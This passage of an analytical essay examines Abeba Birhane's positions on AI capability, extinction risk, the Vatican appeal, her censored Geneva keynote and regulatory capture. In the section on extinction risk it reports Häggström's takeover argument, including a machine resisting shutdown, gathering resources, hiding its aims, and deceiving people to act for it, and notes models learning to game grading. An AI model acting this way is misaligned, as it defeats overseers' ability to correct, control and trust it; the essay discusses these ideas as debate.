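The research group Epoch AI used a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against what they would expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. That mismatch supports Birhane's demand for rigorous testing before anyone uses these systems.

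Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 is too vague for either test to confirm or refute, though the rise in Remote Labor Index scores makes it look less far-fetched than the signatories suggested. Their complaint about her evidence is still sound, because the three executives she relied on all had products to sell and wouldn't be impartial even if the forecast were correct.

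Birhane makes a more durable version of her claim in her 2024 slides, where she says that machine learning becomes less capable as a problem becomes more socially complex. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but a firm can't check whether an applicant it rejected would have made a good colleague, because it never sees that person work there. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch's test shows how well models make such judgements, so progress on them doesn't refute this version of her claim.

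### How likely extinction is

In eolas Magazine, Birhane complains about regulation "increasingly preoccupied with hypothetical risks". She doesn't say there that extinction is impossible, and she gives no probability for it in the magazine, her slides or her article with Shrishak. Judging by these texts, she dismisses the subject without having argued at length that the danger is small.

Her other views suggest that AI has no aims that could turn it against anyone, because it has no agency, and that it couldn't operate without people, who label its data and keep it running. But she said on The Radical AI Podcast in 2020 that an autonomous machine might exist one day, so this argument applies only to current systems.

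Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the opposing case. Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who says openly that his sympathies are mainly with AI safety, the field that works on existential risk. His argument has three premises:

1. People can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world.
2. They can do so in the not-too-distant future.
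3. Unless they make sure that its goals fit human values, it may come to pursue other goals at our expense.

He supports the first premise by pointing to evolution, which produced the human brain through a slow, crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design. He supports the second with the speed of recent progress, which could increase sharply once AI can do AI research.

He supports the third with two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine needn't care about people. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. A machine will usually get further with its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off and it controls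 more resources. It would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to win.

None of this requires a machine to understand anything in a human sense. Häggström also answers the point about dependence by arguing that an AI without robots could deceive or persuade people into acting for it. He mentions early signs of such skills in tests of GPT-4, though he calls them isolated and relatively harmless.

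He accepts that the third premise isn't proven. The orthogonality thesis shows that a clever machine *could* have a dangerous goal, but not that developers' training methods would give it one. A related worry is that current training rewards models for high scores, whether or not they have helped anyone, and that models are learning to game the grading. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

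Birhane's suspicion of company executives is no reason to dismiss Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He and Christiano may still be wrong, since neither can derive a probability from past cases. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, but the one per cent is a guess, and Birhane could fairly object that multiplying guesses by enormous losses can justify almost any policy. To show that the probability is close to zero, however, she would need an argument about how machines acquire goals, and calling the risk hypothetical doesn't provide one.

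She does think AI can do severe damage without being intelligent. In February 2026 she told a committee of the Irish parliament that generative AI is a "major threat" to truth, democratic processes and public trust, according to ADAPT Centre's *Generative AI Poses "Major Threat" to Democracy* (2026). Her example was a fake video in which the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race. The fake video existed, but Connolly won the election, and the claim that such videos endanger democracy as a whole is partly a forecast.

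### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Birhane told eolas Magazine that saying AI may soon be superintelligent or dangerous draws attention and investment, "often away from the real ethical, environmental, and social concerns". Her example from regulation was the compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a rule may not cover a small hiring program that discriminates.

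Häggström treats the question as empirical. If the total attention given to AI safety and AI ethics (work on present harms) is fixed, any increase in attention to safety reduces attention to ethics by the same amount. But if alarming news about extinction makes people more interested in AI's dangers generally, total attention may grow by more than attention to safety does, so ethics also gets more.

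Concern about extinction rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two open letters, so the rest of that year offers a rough test. There are five strands of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits Birhane's view better, as three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.
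- **Google searches.** People searched for prominent AI ethicists and their organizations about as often as before, or more often. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk went with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, slightly less in copyright, and no clear change in most other topics.
- **Twitter followers.** Leading critics of present harms seem to have gained followers faster during and after the surge.
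- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms that November.
- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change could have crowded out concern about air pollution, which kills people now. Rich countries mostly took up the climate after getting their air pollution under control, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

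Häggström concludes that AI ethics probably gained considerable attention and money that year, but warns that confounding factors rule out firm conclusions about cause. ChatGPT had made all AI topics more popular, and ethics might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also plan grants months ahead. He cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023) that avoids the confounding effect of ChatGPT. People who read about AI safety concerns then showed more support for tackling present harms, although attitudes in an experiment may not carry over to budgets and laws.

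This evidence counts against a general claim that warnings about extinction hold back other work. It doesn't test what Birhane says about European regulation in later years, and she names no law that dropped a protection against discrimination because legislators worried about extinction. Häggström also found that people in AI safety rarely ask AI ethicists to step back. He quotes Hinton's view that replacement by a smarter intelligence is a more serious threat than bias, but that society must urgently confront bias.

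Birhane's complaint about distraction also covers promises of AGI, which give governments a reason to spend. The five strands concern warnings that AI may kill everyone, which give governments a reason to slow down. Shrishak and Birhane wrote about the promises and quoted a plan in which the Commission expects new models to bring a leap towards AGI.

Their figures show how much is at stake but not how much of it is due to hype. The Commission expects its generative AI project to cost about €7 million over three years. It also paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, but ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022, so belief in AGI can hardly explain all of that spending. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, but that includes their non-AI work. The EU's plan to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years is better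 evidence, because inflated expectations could influence plans for the future.

### The Vatican declaration

In September 2025 Birhane wrote a joint appeal with several of the people best known for warning about extinction. The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation had invited them to a working group on AI for its World Meeting on Human Fraternity. After several online meetings, the group met in Rome to write the text line by line. Birhane, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the physicist Max Tegmark attended in person, while Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari joined online, according to LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), a newsletter by one of the drafters. The discussions were sometimes heated, and the group debated what "superintelligence" meant.

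The result, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, begins with harms that AI already causes, including wider inequality and environmental damage, before turning to superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is clear public consent and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably. Under its proposals, AI could not make life-or-death decisions or have legal personhood or rights, and an independent body would enforce a binding treaty. It also calls on scientists and politicians to listen to data workers. The passages on rights and data workers match what Birhane had argued since 2020, though that doesn't show that she wrote them.

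The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in the text, but the subject came up. Cornelius Boersch, an investor in the group, recalls in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* that risks dominated the meetings and that many of the scientists were worried about controlling advanced AI, and even about a threat to humanity's existence. He doesn't say whether Birhane shared these worries.

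A copy of the appeal that includes names, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists her among its 18 drafters. In a later statement, quoted in Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she didn't mention superintelligence. She called the appeal "an important move" towards a future in which dignity and justice guide AI. She said that future would require "confronting ugly realities", including big technology companies and governments using AI "to power genocide and enable mass surveillance".

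Two months later she and Shrishak published their attack on talk of AGI and superintelligence. The two positions are partly compatible, because someone can support a ban on building superintelligence without believing that anybody is close to building it. But a government that adopted the ban would have to define superintelligence and judge how close developers were to it. Its officials would need to discuss the subject in detail, with better evidence than the statements of three chief executives.

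## What she says about corporate power and AI for Good

In July 2024 Birhane told the Associated Press that she had "zero confidence" that the AI industry would adopt her recommendations, according to ABC News. She had asked the field to reward justice, fairness and privacy as well as performance. She said companies had never accepted such advice and "probably never will". She therefore wants strong regulation that governments can enforce.

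Companies sometimes change without a law. In 2022, after years of criticism, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its face-analysis service. That is hard to reconcile with "never", but it fits her view that bad publicity works.

### The Geneva keynote

Birhane took her complaint about corporate power to the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, where she gave a keynote on 8 July 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the summit every year. She had turned down its earlier invitations to panels and fireside chats. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that she accepted this time because a keynote would let her reach people who needed to hear her message. In a post on her lab's website, Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*,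 says that she sent the organizers an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. ITU had advertised her among its featured speakers, alongside executives from Salesforce, Amazon and Sony.

She arrived just after eight in the morning for what she thought was a rehearsal. The organizers praised her work at length, then told her she couldn't go on stage with her slides. She could switch to a fireside chat without visuals or change the presentation.

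Birhane and the organizers went through her presentation slide by slide. She removed the mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also took out a slide about Meta "torrenting" data (downloading it through file-sharing networks), which she considers illegal. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organizers told her to drop it or add hundreds of other logos, so that it no longer incriminated those five companies. When she wouldn't, they told her to withdraw, but they reversed that decision about ten minutes later. Another speaker had casually suggested that she talk to *The New York Times*, and Birhane suspects that this worried them.

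Her later account, recorded at the Mozilla Festival (MozFest) for the podcast Computer Says Maybe, is harsher. She described the organizers, whom she had called "very friendly" in the first interview, as three big men in black suits, one of them a senior ITU official. She said they had also warned her not to speak the forbidden words on stage, and that she had two and a half hours' notice instead of two. These differences don't affect the main sequence of events, and she named a witness, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who spoke after her.

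She wore a keffiyeh for the talk and was "shaking inside". Some people walked out, and others applauded loudly at the end. The official video is missing the first five or six minutes, and she says the organizers never told her why.

### The organizers' side

Coda Story, which published a shortened version of her post as an essay, asked ITU for comment. ITU replied that all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society" and did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told the outlet that nobody from ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologized. At MozFest she said that ITU had confirmed the censorship to journalists, but the reply Coda Story reported did not go that far.

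ITU doesn't seem to have published a detailed account of the negotiation, so almost everything known about it comes from Birhane. Jefford (2025) presented the pressure as her allegation when introducing an interview with her in the Geneva Solutions newsletter. In its closing statement, ITU (2025) reported more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries and didn't mention the dispute.

The organizers may have had in mind a rule against discussing particular actors. After the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2024, its secretariat cut parts of a workshop from the official video. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), it cited a code of conduct under which participants should focus on issues "rather than on particular actors". The workshop had covered Saudi Arabia and several Latin American countries, but the secretariat removed only the references to Saudi Arabia. ITU hasn't publicly invoked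 such a rule in Birhane's case, though one would explain the odd request for hundreds of extra logos. Such a rule would also favour the companies, because their executives could still promote their products by name while critics had to speak in general terms.

Birhane concluded that ITU wants to protect business, not people. She based this on a count of the summit's 82 main-stage speakers, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organizations. Industry was the largest group but not a majority, since the other 37 speakers came from none of the three. The count shows whom the organizers chose to hear, but not that a sponsor asked for the cuts, and she hasn't claimed to know of one that did.

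Much of what she had to remove concerned a war and the states involved in it. An agency with 194 member states has diplomatic reasons to keep an accusation of genocide off its stage, whatever its sponsors want. The objections to the Meta slide and the logos are better evidence for her argument about corporate power, since the slide and the logos identified companies.

### What she argued on stage

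Birhane called the talk "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that social and political problems have technical solutions. In Digital Watch's transcript, *AI for social good* (2025), which starts a few minutes into the talk, she argues that AI products often don't do what their makers promise, that their data favour people who are already powerful, and that the companies behind them do harm elsewhere. She compares using these products on old political problems to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

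Her example of a broken promise was Builder.ai, a company that sold software development as the work of AI. She said it had turned out to be using thousands of engineers in India and had collapsed a few weeks earlier. If customers paid for automation and got hidden human labour, the company misled them. But she made it sound as if exposure had caused the collapse. Builder.ai failed after it sharply reduced its past sales figures and a lender seized much of its cash. The case is better evidence of dishonest selling than of AI's limits.

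Her second example was Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to assess welfare applications after a decade of Dutch welfare scandals. Her slides, *AI for Social Good* (Birhane, 2025), cite a June 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. She said the city "did everything right" by leaving out names, ages, nationalities and postal areas, using only 15 criteria and inviting outsiders to criticize the design. It still had to stop the project because, in her view, the algorithm could not tackle "inherently social issues".

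This is her most interesting case, because people usually respond to a bad algorithm by saying it should have been built more carefully. She didn't tell the audience what had gone wrong, though, so they couldn't judge whether the fault lay in this design or in scoring welfare applicants at all. One failure also doesn't prove that every such system must fail. Amsterdam's decision to stop could even reassure a supporter of AI for Good, since the city looked for problems and acted on what it found.

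She then argued that the trouble affects every stage of preparing data. To clean C4, a huge collection of web text, Google discarded pages containing any of more than 400 "bad" words. Auditors found that this disproportionately removed African-American English and writing by LGBTQ people, including material on sexual health. According to her slides, 12 institutions and companies supplied over half of the datasets used to benchmark AI models in more than 26,000 papers. She presented this as proof of a Western slant, but some of the 12 are in China, so it is better evidence that benchmarking relies heavily on a few organizations.

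Her figure for energy was less reliable. She told the audience that the International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 4.5 per cent of the world's energy, and called this a conservative estimate. Her slide on resources instead cites Patel and colleagues (2024). The agency projected that year that data centres would use just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030, and electricity is only part of energy use.

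At the end of the talk, she called on the UN to drop its partnerships with companies whose government contracts, she said, were accelerating war. *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, an open letter circulated the week before the summit, had made a similar appeal. She also wanted governments to regulate cloud computing as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. States commonly restrict exports of dual-use goods, but she didn't explain how the rules would work for cloud providers, which rent out computing power and may not know what customers do with it.

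### How the phrase protects companies

Birhane told Goudarzi that companies use AI for social good "as a shield". They point to their work on rights and sustainability while selling technology that, she says, fuels war. In a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, she said the "social good" label lets companies tell the public that not everything about AI is bad "and you can't criticize us". She linked the label's appeal to a growing grassroots movement to refuse AI.

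She is right that a company can't answer criticism of a bad contract by pointing to a good project. The same logic limits her own argument, because a company's military contracts are a reason to doubt its motives and perhaps to boycott it, but they don't show whether its flood forecasts or medical software work.

Birhane calls the wider problem "capture". She told Computer Says Maybe that the ITU was "completely captured" by technology companies. According to Trinity College Dublin, she told the Irish parliament in February 2026 that OpenAI and other large firms operate in Ireland on the scale of infrastructure without enough democratic oversight.

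In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to turn the accusation of regulatory capture into something researchers can study. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, political donations and the "revolving door" of officials moving into company jobs and back. Others concern language, including hype, playing the victim and governments adopting the industry's framing of an issue.

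They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, and the team used these to test the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, or breaking or stretching existing law. Officials and companies most often justified themselves by saying that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or by complaining of red tape (15).

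The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum's articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. This made the dataset cleaner, but another pair of readers might well settle on different labels.

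The study would also count unsuccessful lobbying as an instance of capture, even though the team quotes a definition in which capture occurs when regulators "consistently adopt" the policies that the regulated companies favour. The team acknowledges that it didn't measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics change the law. The study is therefore useful as a catalogue of what to look for, but it can't support the team's conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, because that conclusion needs evidence about outcomes.

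In Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), Birhane called the paper's findings "an urgent call to action" for researchers and policymakers. The paper's remedies draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. They include binding rules for contact between officials and industry, declarations of conflicts of interest, and support for independent audits and investigative journalism. Birhane's lab receives money from foundations, including MacArthur and Luminate. The paper names these funders, as she would want industry-funded researchers to do.

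### What she would put in its place

Birhane told the AI Now Institute that she would abandon the term "AI for good". She would rather support small organizations that build technology for their own communities, which she said do excellent work and seldom describe it that way. She told Goudarzi about small models built for one purpose and controlled by communities. Governments use algorithms to catch welfare fraudsters and to predict which prisoners will reoffend. She wants them to build tools that catch wealthy tax evaders or help prisoners return to society instead, but she thinks nobody does because there is no money in it and the powerful don't want it.

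She also wants companies to be required to test their products before selling them. She told Goudarzi that a toaster has to meet safety standards, while generative AI reaches the public on a "trust me bro" basis. She asked the summit to judge itself by what changes in people's lives, not by attendance or the number of apps. A year later, ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) opened by reporting more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries.

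Other critics would rather work inside the process. In July 2026, ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) welcomed the agency's new AI for Good Global Commission and asked for civil society to have a meaningful part in it. Birhane has both sat on the UN's advisory body and spoken at Access Now's *Not AI for Good*, a counter-event to the summit.

The main objection to her position is that some AI plainly helps people. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI software. Without it, two radiologists read every X-ray. With it, the software first estimated the risk, and a single radiologist then read most of the images. In early results published in 2023, screening with the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 without it. The rate of false alarms was similar, and the radiologists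 had 44 per cent less reading to do. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die, because some tumours would never have harmed them, but few claims about AI's benefits have evidence this good.

Birhane doesn't discuss the trial in these interviews, but she does address similar claims. She told Goudarzi that it is difficult to say whether AI does good without naming the application. Her own doubts concerned generative AI, because she finds it hard to see benefits that outweigh its use of energy, water, data taken without consent and badly paid labour. She told the AI Now Institute that governments should demand sound evidence of benefit instead of acting on "potentials and promises", as they do now. She added that visible gains, such as wider internet access, can hide slower damage to a society.

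The trial meets her demand for evidence because it had a narrow task, a comparison group and a result that other researchers can check. It fits less well with her belief that useful AI must shed its "capitalist drives", because the software was a commercial product and no community group built it. The trial better supports her claim, made on Computer Says Maybe, that problems such as hunger and discrimination need political will before they need technology. The Swedish software could help only because a public screening programme was already inviting the women and paying for the scans.
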